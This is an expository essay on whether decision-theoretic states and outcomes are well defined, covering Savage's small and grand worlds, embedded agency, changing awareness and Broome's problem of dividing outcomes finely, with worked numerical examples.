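# Whether world states and outcomes are well defined for agents that are part of the world

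## Acts, states and outcomes, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of a choice depends on things the chooser does not know. It usually starts from a table in which each row is an action the agent can take, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell is the result of taking that action if the world is that way. The statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on such tables in 1954. For many everyday problems, they are easy to fill in.

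When the agent is part of the world that the table's columns describe, it is much less clear whether anyone can write the table down, or what should go in the cells. A brain is a physical object, and so is a computer running a decision program. Other parts of the world can predict, copy or alter the agent, and its choice is also an event in the world.

### Savage's omelette

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the model with an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish making the omelette. There is a sixth egg, which may be rotten, and you must either use it or waste it. Savage considers three acts and two states, which give six outcomes.

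| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

A state is a way things might be that the agent does not choose. Together, the state and the act determine the outcome. An outcome is what results, described in all the detail the agent cares about. Savage calls outcomes "consequences" and includes anything that could matter to a person, such as money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others, or the will of God.

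An act is something the agent can choose to do. Savage sees no point in counting two acts as different if they lead to the same outcome in every state, so he defines an act as a function that gives an outcome for each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function *f* with *f*(good) = six-egg omelette and *f*(rotten) = no omelette, five good eggs destroyed. Cracking the egg with the left hand is the same act as cracking it with the right, unless the choice of hand affects the omelette or you care which hand you use.

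To compare rows, the theory uses two sets of numbers. A probability P(*s*) measures how likely the agent thinks each state is, and a utility *u* measures how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(*f*) = P(*s*₁) × *u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + P(*s*₂) × *u*(*f*(*s*₂)) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9.

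| | Good (0.9) | Rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Saucer | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Throw away | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |

Breaking the egg into the bowl is the best act by a narrow margin. Breaking it into the saucer is best if the probability of a good egg is between 0.25 and 0.875, and throwing it away unopened is best if the probability is below 0.25.

Savage derives such numbers from preferences among acts. He proves that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility for some P and *u*. The Stanford encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that the proof needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform. Some of these assignments pair a state with an outcome whose description doesn't fit it. One of the entry's examples is an act that yields a miserable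 wet stroll whether or not it rains. In the omelette case, some function assigns "five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed" to the state in which the sixth egg is rotten, although all five good eggs are then in the omelette and none is left to destroy.

### What the writer of a table has already settled

The outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about. Savage gives the example of a shopper who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, before a picnic at an unknown place. If the cells read "owns a bathing suit" and "owns a racket", the shopper's preference between them flips on learning that there will be no water nearby, so part of the value depends on the state (the column) and is missing from the cell. Savage's remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, for example as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while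 the friends swim. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, requires more generally that each outcome settle every matter the agent intrinsically cares about, and that acts and states have value only as means to outcomes.

The states must also not depend on the act. Joyce describes a man who likes to drink at parties, has to drive home, and draws two columns, "car accident" and "no accident". Drinking is worth −100 in the first column and 1 in the second, while abstaining is worth −101 and 0. Drinking is one point better in each column, so it seems he should drink whatever he believes about accidents. This is terrible advice because drinking makes an accident more likely, so each act needs its own probabilities. If the chance of an accident were 0.2 after drinking and 0.01 after abstaining (again invented figures), drinking would be worth −19.2 and abstaining −1.01.

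Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, takes Savage to require that states be causally independent of the act. Others require that the act not be evidence about the state. These requirements differ in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the choice in advance, because the act doesn't affect the prediction but is evidence about it. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on causal decision theory, points out that Savage's framework has no good way to express independence if that means probabilistic independence. This is because Savage assigns probabilities to sets of states, and an act is not a set of states.

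Savage deals with missing states and missing acts by describing the problem in more detail. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage splits the two states into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. He likewise splits "break into bowl" into several acts that differ in what the cook does if the omelette is spoiled, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant. A chain of decisions then becomes a single choice of a policy, a rule fixing what to do in every situation that might come up. Savage grants that nobody could carry this through, since it would mean choosing one policy for the rest of one's life in its smallest details. He thinks that even planning a picnic this way is beyond human powers.

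His repairs also work only for gaps that somebody has noticed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. The columns of her decision table are "moth eats pear" and "moth fails to eat pear". She has no column for the moth eating native plants instead and no row for using a targeted chemical, so her calculation may leave out what matters most even if her arithmetic is correct.

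Finally, someone has to be able to write the table. In textbook cases this is the author, who stands outside the kitchen and knows what each act would do in each state. Bradley says that the theory recommends an option only once a problem has this form, and that some problems can't be put in this form because the agent can't identify the options, the relevant factors or the consequences. He means ordinary ignorance, but an agent inside the world has a further reason to doubt that it can write the table.

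### An agent inside the world

In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can model the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her choice is another fact about that environment.

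Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every computable environment it could be facing and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent can reason about and improve itself, and they warn that these features are closely connected.

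Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, so the states may not be independent of the act. Suppose the world contains two robots with the same program and the same experiences, each choosing between two moves. A decision table for the first robot would have the second robot's moves as its columns, which makes four cells. But identical programs with identical inputs make the same move, so two of those cells can never occur. The first robot could treat the second's move as a state or as part of its own act, and Demski and Garrabrant say that which is right depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". The list of available acts is also in doubt, because a robot that controls both bodies has different options from a robot that controls one.

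Emmy's size threatens the completeness of the cells and, again, the known menu. A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would have to be as big as she is. She therefore needs coarse descriptions, in terms of tables and chairs, and has to be able to think of possibilities that were on no earlier list. However, Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions exactly and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. The contents of the cells would then be settled, but the agent would not know them, because of limits on its reasoning rather than a lack of observations. Savage's theory excludes this case because, as he notes, his idealised person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that has a proof or a disproof.

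Emmy's main problem is that she has no function from actions to outcomes, and no one outside the world to write her table. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, made by an agent that cares only about money. If the agent knows its own workings well enough, it can be certain that it will take the ten. To evaluate the five, it must still calculate how probable each result is given that it takes the five. A conditional probability is a ratio, P(B given A) = P(B and A) / P(A). Here A is taking the five, so P(A) and P(B and A) are both zero, and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. From outside, this calculation isn't needed, because whoever posed the problem has said what each bill is worth.

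Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do makes the ratio well defined, but doesn't guarantee that the ratio is sensible or that the agent reasons well from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane at the time, so it keeps going left.

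People take the ten dollars without difficulty, as they acknowledge, so agents inside the world evidently do something that works. Demski and Garrabrant's examples show formal methods failing to recover the table from within the world, but it would take a further argument to show that no such table exists.

### Three things called a "world state"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "state of the world", which covers at least three different things.

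In physics, a state usually means a configuration at one time, such as where everything in a kitchen is at eight o'clock, including the cook and the molecules in the eggshell. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a configuration of everything at eight, including the cook's brain, already fixes what the cook does a minute later. If the state leaves out the brain, it no longer fixes the act, but then we have to define the boundary between the cook and the kitchen.

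"State" can also mean a complete history of the world over all time. The last item on Savage's list of things a person might be uncertain about is the entire past, present and future of the universe. He has no technical objection to something so extended, because his theory makes no formal reference to time. He treats Lincoln's assassination in 1865 as an event that obtains rather than one that occurred. He does object that the example is vague, and he suspects that nobody can remove the vagueness without losing the universality. Embedded agents face another problem, because the history includes the agent's choice. If the egg goes into the bowl in a given history, that history can't be a column in a decision table that also has a row for throwing the egg away.

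The omelette table instead of either of these uses "good" and "rotten", descriptions just fine enough for the decision at hand. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no *relevant* aspect undescribed. By "the world" he means whatever object the person is concerned with, which may be one egg. For Savage, if the object is the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. If the object is the whole dozen, the same sentence covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each way the other eleven eggs could be. The coarse description ignores the differences between these states but doesn't rule any of them out.

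Savage says that in principle there is no harm in using the larger of two worlds, though he prefers to work with what he calls small worlds. This is true as long as the added detail concerns other eggs, but if enough detail is added, it will eventually include the cook.

### What a theory has to supply

A theory of choice for agents like Emmy has three questions to answer, and the proposals made since Savage answer them differently.

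One question is what determines an outcome. In Savage's omelette table, the act and the state together determine it, through a function he wrote down. An embedded agent needs something to replace that function, which could be the laws of physics, its own beliefs or a proof about its own program. It also needs to know how finely a result must be described to count as an outcome.

Another question is what it means to control an abstract feature, a property that many different detailed states share. "Exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten" is such a feature, and twelve states have it. Nobody can bring it about without a particular egg being the rotten one, and it may matter which. So the question "What would happen if exactly one egg were rotten?" may not have a single answer. The move that two identical robots share is also an abstract feature, and neither robot makes it true in quite the way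 a hand breaks an egg.

The last question is whether value should attach to decisions or to states. Savage assigns utility only to outcomes, so an act has value only through its outcomes, but a theory need not do this. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so preferences can apply to any of them. One could also rank whole policies, or the decisions themselves, and then ask whether some assignment of numbers to states of the world would produce that ranking.

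## Savage's car buyer and whether any outcome is final

When a cell in a decision table leaves out something the agent cares about, Savage's remedy is to describe the outcome more fully. Later in the same book, he doubts that this process ever stops.

In Savage's example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money and go without a car. The usual analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments, so its decision table has no uncertain states to list. But the convertible is more fragile, and it makes up for this only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes to spend somewhere warm and scenic. If he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money, he wouldn't buy a car at all. If he feared high inflation, he would rather have a car, or almost any durable good, than cash. Owning the convertible is an act in a larger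 problem rather than a final outcome, because its worth depends on things Jones neither knows nor chooses.

Cash, like a car, is not a final outcome. Savage grants that a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and he simplifies by letting the best of them stand for the cash. He calls a consequence "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated" and expects that in most isolated decisions, people will have to treat acts with uncertain results as if they were sure outcomes. He then tries to work out when they can safely do so.

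### A small world inside a larger one

Savage imagines a person whose only decision is how to live from now on. In this *grand world*, the states leave nothing uncertain and the outcomes are final. He says he talks about it "tongue in cheek", but he needs it as a standard for judging smaller problems.

It is unclear what a final outcome would be. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, takes Savage to mean experiences, such as an amount of pleasure or pain. Drechsler objects that we would then have no natural way to describe the states that bring these experiences about. Experiences also don't seem final for everyone. A parent may care what happens to her children after she dies, which she won't experience.

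Suppose there is a grand world, and someone offers Jones a choice of lottery tickets. The possible prizes are the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars and nothing. Savage constructs a small world for this choice.

- A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "A red ball comes out of the drum" covers every grand-world state in which one does, whatever happens to Jones's vacation, health or savings.
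- A small-world outcome is a grand-world act, so it gives a final outcome for each grand-world state. "Convertible" might give a drive along the coast in some of these states and a car standing in a garage in others.
- A small-world act, such as accepting a particular ticket, is a function from small-world states to small-world outcomes.

Each small-world act *f* corresponds to exactly one grand-world act *F*. In the grand-world state *s*, a ticket pays the prize *f*(*s̄*), where *s̄* is the small-world state that contains *s*. The ticket's outcome *F*(*s*) is what that prize yields in *s*, so *F*(*s*) = [*f*(*s̄*)](*s*).

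By definition, Jones prefers one ticket to another exactly when he prefers the corresponding grand-world act, so the small world always ranks the tickets correctly. Its probabilities can still be wrong. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if Jones's preferences in it satisfy the theory's seven postulates and the probabilities and utilities that represent them match those of the grand world. The probability of a small-world state must equal the total probability of the grand-world states in it, and the utility of a prize must equal its expected utility in the grand world. In a *pseudo-microcosm*, the preferences need only satisfy the postulates. Savage proves that the utilities still always match, which he finds somewhat surprising, but the probabilities may not.

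### One small table and two larger ones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the convertible is worth 10 to Jones if he gets his vacation and 2 if he doesn't, and that winning nothing is worth 0. He thinks the vacation has a probability of 0.5, so the convertible is worth 6 to him on average. He can bet on red, which has a probability of 0.6, or on black, and he wins the convertible if his bet is correct.

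| | Red (0.6) | Black (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

The draw has nothing to do with the vacation. Splitting each column according to whether Jones gets his vacation gives a larger table.

| | Red, vacation (0.3) | Red, no vacation (0.3) | Black, vacation (0.2) | Black, no vacation (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
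| Bet on red | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2.4 |

The two tables agree, so Jones loses nothing by treating the convertible as if it were a final outcome.

Jones could instead bet on whether his employer wins a large contract, which also has a probability of 0.6. The small table is the same except that "contract" replaces "red", and it favours betting on the contract by 3.6 to 2.4. But if the firm wins the contract, Jones will probably have to work through the summer.

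| | Contract, vacation (0.15) | Contract, no vacation (0.45) | No contract, vacation (0.35) | No contract, no vacation (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the contract | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Bet against it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |

Jones should bet against the contract. The small table is wrong because it values the convertible at 6 in both columns. The convertible is worth 4 on average if the firm wins the contract and 9 if it doesn't.

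An observer who tried to infer Jones's beliefs from his bets would also go wrong. Savage derives a formula for the probability Q that such an observer would find. If *h* is the better prize, *g* is the worse one, and E is the grand-world average, then

Q(B) = P(B) × E(*h* − *g* given B) / E(*h* − *g*)

For the contract, this is 0.6 × 4 / 6 = 0.4. The observer would conclude that Jones thinks his firm will probably lose the contract, although he thinks it will probably win. Yet 0.4 is the number that makes the small table rank the bets correctly. The bets satisfy all the postulates except one, which requires a supply of very improbable states. A finely divided roulette wheel could provide these. With the wheel added, the bets form a pseudo-microcosm, and Jones's choices would not reveal the observer's mistake.

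Adding a third prize would reveal the problem. Suppose a thousand dollars is worth 5 to Jones whatever happens. He prefers the convertible to the money overall, by 6 to 5, but given that his firm wins the contract, he prefers the money, by 5 to 4. One of the postulates requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same given any event with positive probability, so this small world isn't even a pseudo-microcosm. Savage thinks that enlarging the small world somewhat can generally repair such failures. But as the two-prize case shows, satisfying the postulates doesn't guarantee that the description is fine enough.

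The condition that does guarantee correct probabilities is that E(*f* − *f*′ given B) = E(*f* − *f*′) for any two prizes *f* and *f*′ and any small-world event B of positive probability. So the convertible can serve as an outcome in a table without being final, provided that the average difference in value between it and each other prize is the same in each column as it is overall.

Savage finds no way to check this condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thinks we can be confident of it in an ordinary lottery, because the numbers drawn don't usually affect what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to anyone. He thinks a pseudo-microcosm is unlikely to fool him, but admits that the lack of a usable criterion is a reason for caution. His confidence seems justified for drums and dice, which people design to have no connection with the rest of life, but less so for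 illnesses, contracts and the weather, which are the sort of thing people put in the columns of real decision tables.

### Joyce on refinement and Binmore on large worlds

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, says that Savage's formula is sure to give correct expected utilities only in grand-world decisions, where the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. People face small-world decisions, so Joyce thinks any acceptable theory must have a formula that gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities. He calls this property *partition invariance* and finds it in Richard Jeffrey's theory. There, the desirability of a proposition X, or how good it would be to learn that X is true, is

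des(X) = P(E₁ given X) × des(X and E₁) + P(E₂ given X) × des(X and E₂) + …

where E₁, E₂ and so on are any set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Let X be "Jones bets on the contract". With two columns, the formula gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because the value in the first cell is the desirability of betting on the contract and the firm's winning it, which is 4. With four columns, the answer is again 2.4. Refining the table no longer changes the result, and the calculation doesn't need to end in final outcomes.

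But Jones still has to know that the first cell should contain a 4. He can work this out by thinking about his vacation, the detail the small table was supposed to let him ignore. Partition invariance ensures that a coarse calculation agrees with a fine one if the entries in both are correct, but it doesn't supply the entries.

Jeffrey's theory also treats an act as evidence about the state, which many philosophers think gives bad advice in Newcomb's problem. Joyce agrees that the theory fails as a guide to action, but defends it as an account of rational desire that any adequate theory of choice needs, including causal decision theory. In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) reports Joyce's objection that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory doesn't apply to small-world decisions. Stern argues that it does apply if we interpret Lewis's hypotheses about what depends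 on the act as causal models.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, seems to conclude, contrary to Joyce, that Savage's theory is valid *only* in small worlds. He calls a world small if you can always "look before you leap" in it. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a large world as one where you can't cross some bridges before you come to them.

Binmore begins by asking why decisions should be consistent, which is all the postulates require. Physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two are inconsistent where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. He thinks consistency is valuable as the result of a process in which a decision-maker, Alice, asks herself what she would believe after each piece of news she might receive. If her answers conflict, she has reason to distrust her gut feelings, and she adjusts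 them until the conflict disappears. Savage did something similar when Maurice Allais pointed out that his choices among some gambles were inconsistent. Alice can complete this process only if she can examine all the possible news in advance. Binmore says that in science we can't even guess which states people will consider reasonable in the future.

To support his reading, Binmore cites Savage as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. This goes beyond what Savage wrote, because Savage uses these words about planning a whole life in its smallest details, and he adds that looking before leaping is still the proper subject of his theory. The theory would apply exactly to Savage's idealised grand decision if anyone were capable of using it there.

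Joyce and Binmore therefore disagree less than they seem to. Joyce asks when the formula gives the right answer, and Binmore asks when a person can have beliefs worth putting into it. They can both be right, and if they are, a world detailed enough to guarantee the right answer is usually too large for the person using the formula to have such beliefs about.

### Discovering something that was not in the table

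People sometimes face a contingency they hadn't thought of. Savage can add a column to the table for it, but he has no rule for whether or how the old probabilities and utilities should change. Dietrich (2018) proposes such rules in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*. His example is a planner deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner has never thought of tsunamis, his states are not exhaustive. If he has thought of them but doesn't distinguish a tsunami from the east from one from the west, his states are exhaustive but coarse. An agent's list of outcomes can also be incomplete or coarse.

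The economists Karni and Vierø proposed an influential rule for probabilities in 2013. As Dietrich explains, they model an agent who discovers new acts, new outcomes, or new links between them. They take acts as basic and define a state as a function from acts to outcomes, so a state says what each act would lead to. Two acts and two outcomes give four such states, and discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Their agent revises its probabilities by *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old states unchanged:

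P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to a quiet future and 0.1 to an earthquake, and then learns about tsunamis. If he gives a tsunami a probability of 0.2, the other two shrink to 0.72 and 0.08, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. If he later ruled out a tsunami, he would be back at 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio rule doesn't determine the probability he should give the tsunami.

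Dietrich allows states and outcomes to become both finer and more exhaustive. He proves that six axioms characterise an agent who maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules when that level changes.

- The utilities of surviving outcomes change only by an increasing affine transformation, which means multiplying them all by one positive number and adding another number to them all.
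- The probabilities of surviving events change proportionally, much as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events keep exactly the same probability throughout, and Dietrich interprets these probabilities as objective risks.

If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

For example, suppose the planner assigns utilities of 10 to cheap electricity, 4 to expensive electricity and 0 to a blackout. If he then thinks of a flooded reactor, he may want to assign 0 to that and move the other three to 100, 94 and 90. Adding 90 to each leaves the differences between them the same, so he is still indifferent between expensive electricity for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of cheap electricity and a 60% chance of a blackout.

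Limited awareness can also make an act impossible to represent. Dietrich describes an act that makes someone rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails, and may also make him sick in cold weather. An agent who thinks only about wealth and the coin can represent this act without the sickness. But an agent who treats heads and tails as one state can't represent it as a function, because that state would have to lead to both wealth and poverty.

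These rules help least with Jones's original problem. Suppose he thinks of "convertible" as one outcome and then realises that it covers "convertible with a vacation" and "convertible without one". These two outcomes replace the old one, and the rule for utilities doesn't constrain their values. If an agent discovered that its physics was wrong, it might have to replace all of its old outcomes, and then the rule would not constrain anything. Other formal tools, such as Cartesian frames, relate coarser and finer descriptions of a choice.

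Binmore's argument also casts doubt on keeping the old ratios. Alice may have thought that one event was more likely than another without examining either very closely. Binmore says that if something then happens whose implications she hadn't explored, she would be foolish not to think again, and that she may then reverse the comparison. For example, if the planner learns about tsunamis from a report and also reads there that earthquakes are common offshore, he shouldn't keep the ratio at nine to one.

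A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split this into two steps, where the planner first adds the tsunami while keeping the ratio and then updates on the report in the usual way. This seems right when the discovery comes with evidence that the planner can state. It doesn't help if he has no new evidence and has only thought harder about what he already knew. Binmore says there is currently no formal model of how to decide where to direct such thinking. The ratio rule is therefore most plausible for discoveries that add possibilities without giving any reason to reconsider the old ones.

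### Whether an agent could hold the grand world in principle

So far, the obstacle to using the grand world has been that it is too large for a human being. One might go further and claim that no embedded agent could hold it even in principle, because it contains the agent's own deliberation.

One argument for this is that any model leaves something out. Drechsler argues that only the world itself is infinitely refined, so a grand-world model that abstracts from the world can't be infinitely refined. Drechsler adds that we can't solve this by leaving out only what is irrelevant, because any aspect of the world could become relevant to some decision. If this argument works, it applies equally to an author outside the world, so it doesn't show that embedded agents have a special problem.

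The problem of fitting a full model of the world inside the agent is more specific to agents that are part of the world, but self-reference alone doesn't make such a model impossible. A program can contain a complete description of its own code. A few laws and starting conditions can also describe a world much larger than the description, though the agent may be unable to work out most of what follows from them.

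The argument from deliberation is different, because a grand-world state that includes Jones's whole deliberation already contains his choice, as a complete history does, and so can't be a column in his table. He could avoid this by counting his deliberation as part of the act instead of the state. This works if his deliberation makes a difference only through the choice he makes.

Often it does make a difference. The dealer may sell the sedan while Jones is thinking. Savage recognises this drawback of deliberating, since he recommends looking before leaping only "in so far as the looking is not unreasonably time-consuming and otherwise expensive". Jones could add rows for "decide now" and "think for another hour", but choosing between those also takes time, and that delay has its own drawbacks. An observer with unlimited time could perhaps fill in the whole table, including what Jones would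 lose by each way of deliberating. It is hard to see how Jones could do so before he decides, because filling in the table would be part of the deliberation whose drawbacks he was trying to enter. This gives him a reason beyond ordinary ignorance to settle for a small world, but it doesn't show that the complete table doesn't exist.

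## Maurice's holiday and how finely outcomes may be divided

Outcomes can also be described too finely. Savage recommends describing them more fully, but if an agent may describe outcomes as finely as it likes, no choice it makes will break the theory's rules.

The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with a man called Maurice, whose case is set out in detail in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018). If Maurice can either stay home or go to Rome, he stays home. If he can go to Rome or go mountaineering, he goes to Rome. But if he can go mountaineering or stay home, he goes mountaineering, because staying home would make him look like a coward.

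Let H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering, and let ">" mean that Maurice prefers the option on the left. His preferences form the cycle H > R > M > H. This violates *transitivity*, which requires anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* to prefer *a* to *c*. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the utility of staying home would have to be greater than itself.

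Maurice can reply that he has four outcomes in mind rather than three, because he counts staying home as two. Staying home when the alternative was Rome (Hr) is pleasant, but staying home when the alternative was the mountains (Hm) is cowardly.

| Maurice can choose | "Home" as one outcome | "Home" as two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | H > R | Hr > R |
| Rome or mountaineering | R > M | R > M |
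| Mountaineering or home | M > H | M > Hm |

His preferences are now Hr > R > M > Hm, an ordinary ranking with no cycle, though he makes the same choices as before.

It would be wrong to ban dividing outcomes more finely, because it is often natural to do so. In an example from Amartya Sen, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you politely take the small apple over the big one. These preferences form a cycle only because the description of the outcomes leaves out manners. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes Emily, who picks a red mug over a blue one more or less arbitrarily and then refuses £1 to swap them. If utility depends only on which mug she owns, her behaviour makes no sense. Schwarz lets utility reflect everything that motivates her, including a reluctance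 to give up what is already hers.

### What transitivity still forbids

Broome worries that the same move works for every pattern of choices, however foolish. Suppose we describe each outcome by what the person takes and what they refuse. Maurice's three options then give six outcomes, such as "home, having refused Rome" and "Rome, having refused home". Each can come about in only one of his three choices. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, as H > R and R > M share Rome, and now no two choices do. We can assign a utility of 1 to each outcome he chooses and 0 to each he rejects, so he will maximise utility whatever he does.

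Allowing such fine divisions would also excuse what look like plain mistakes. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, and the gamble as a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do, most prefer the gamble. The numbers are the same in both versions, so the usual verdict is that people are inconsistent. This follows only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome. If a difference in wording can split an outcome, these preferences are consistent.

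Broome uses this problem against what he calls *moderate Humeanism*. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts any preference taken on its own and requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues that a Humean cannot be. Unless something limits how finely we can divide outcomes, he argues, consistency doesn't constrain the preferences that people can act on, so the moderate view ends up counting any pattern of choices as rational.

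### Which differences count

Broome suggests two ways to restore the constraint. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any division but add *rational requirements of indifference*, which require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes if their difference gives no reason to prefer either. If Maurice had to be indifferent between Hr and Hm, his preferences would again be cyclic, because he ranks Rome and mountaineering between them. Whether he has to be indifferent depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason, which Broome leaves open at first.

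The main objection is that both remedies need a theory of which preferences are reasonable in themselves, which Humeans think nobody can supply. The philosopher James Dreier also finds them too strict, since he thinks Maurice can be rational as long as he has his own reasons. The main objection is strong if Broome's rules are meant to cover every odd taste. But someone could require indifference between "200 are saved" and "400 of the 600 die" without taking a view on scratched fingers. This requirement would still depart from Hume, but only slightly.

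Philip Pettit's rule, as Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains, distinguishes two outcomes if and only if they differ in some quality that matters to the agent, and he doesn't define "mattering" by preferences over outcomes. On this view, Maurice may split "home" if he cares about cowardice, and we could look for signs of this in the rest of his life. Pettit thinks we need everyday psychology to tell us what people care about, though Mamou finds his case unconvincing. Theorists who regard utility as just a way of representing preferences, as Savage does, have no independent facts about caring to use. The rule also fails to constrain an agent who cares, for its own sake, about which option they refused. For that agent, every split is legitimate, so transitivity again places no constraint on their preferences.

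Dreier's rule distinguishes two outcomes if the agent would strictly prefer one to the other in some circumstances. He would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and the kind of staying home that he enjoys when the alternative is Rome. Nobody could face this choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying home means turning it down. But if Maurice would prefer to stay home in the imagined case, the special relation between home and the mountains explains the cycle in his preferences. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care about that relation, Dreier would call his preferences irrational.

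Mamou objects with two variations on Maurice. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but for her the special relation is between home and Rome. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She enjoys Rome unless she could have stayed home instead, in which case she gets homesick. She fails Dreier's test because she prefers the mountains to any kind of staying home, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that in the test's imagined case she would choose home over the mountains, because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but her answer doesn't explain her cycle of choices.

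These cases show that testing how an agent divides "home" isn't enough. But they don't refute Dreier's rule in the general form Thoma gives, which would also let Mauricette divide "Rome". Mamou foresees this reply and objects that an agent would have to make many impossible comparisons before settling on a description. With three options and six finely described outcomes, there are fifteen pairs to compare, and only three are choices anyone could face. An observer who sees only what the agent does can't check the other twelve. So we can use Dreier's rule to distinguish a thoughtful Maurice from a careless one only if we can ask him and trust his answers.

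Mamou answers that decision theory was never meant to settle the matter. It takes a description of the problem, assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the agent, and checks whether the preferences are consistent. Choosing the description is the job of a separate theory, which doesn't yet exist. This is a fair account of how people use decision theory, and it means that the axioms alone don't refute the moderate Humean. But the separate theory would then have to settle which differences count, and Mamou grants that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there.

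Jeffrey's theory gives the same answers however one divides up the possibilities, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that Hr is worth 4 to Maurice, Rome 3, mountaineering 2 and Hm 1, and that he thinks staying home has a 0.5 chance of being cowardly. Plain "home" then has a desirability of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, between Rome and mountaineering. There is no cycle, but Maurice doesn't use the value 2.5 in either choice, because he always knows what he would be turning down. Jeffrey's formula relates the value of "home" to the values of its parts. As Mamou points out, it doesn't determine which of these propositions Maurice was evaluating when he chose, so it can't settle whether his original preferences were irrational.

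### Outcomes that mention a rejected option

Dividing outcomes finely causes a different problem for Savage. His proof requires a *constant act* for each outcome, which assigns that outcome to every state. Thoma calls this the most controversial of Savage's assumptions about acts, states and outcomes, and gives the example of an act that makes you very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

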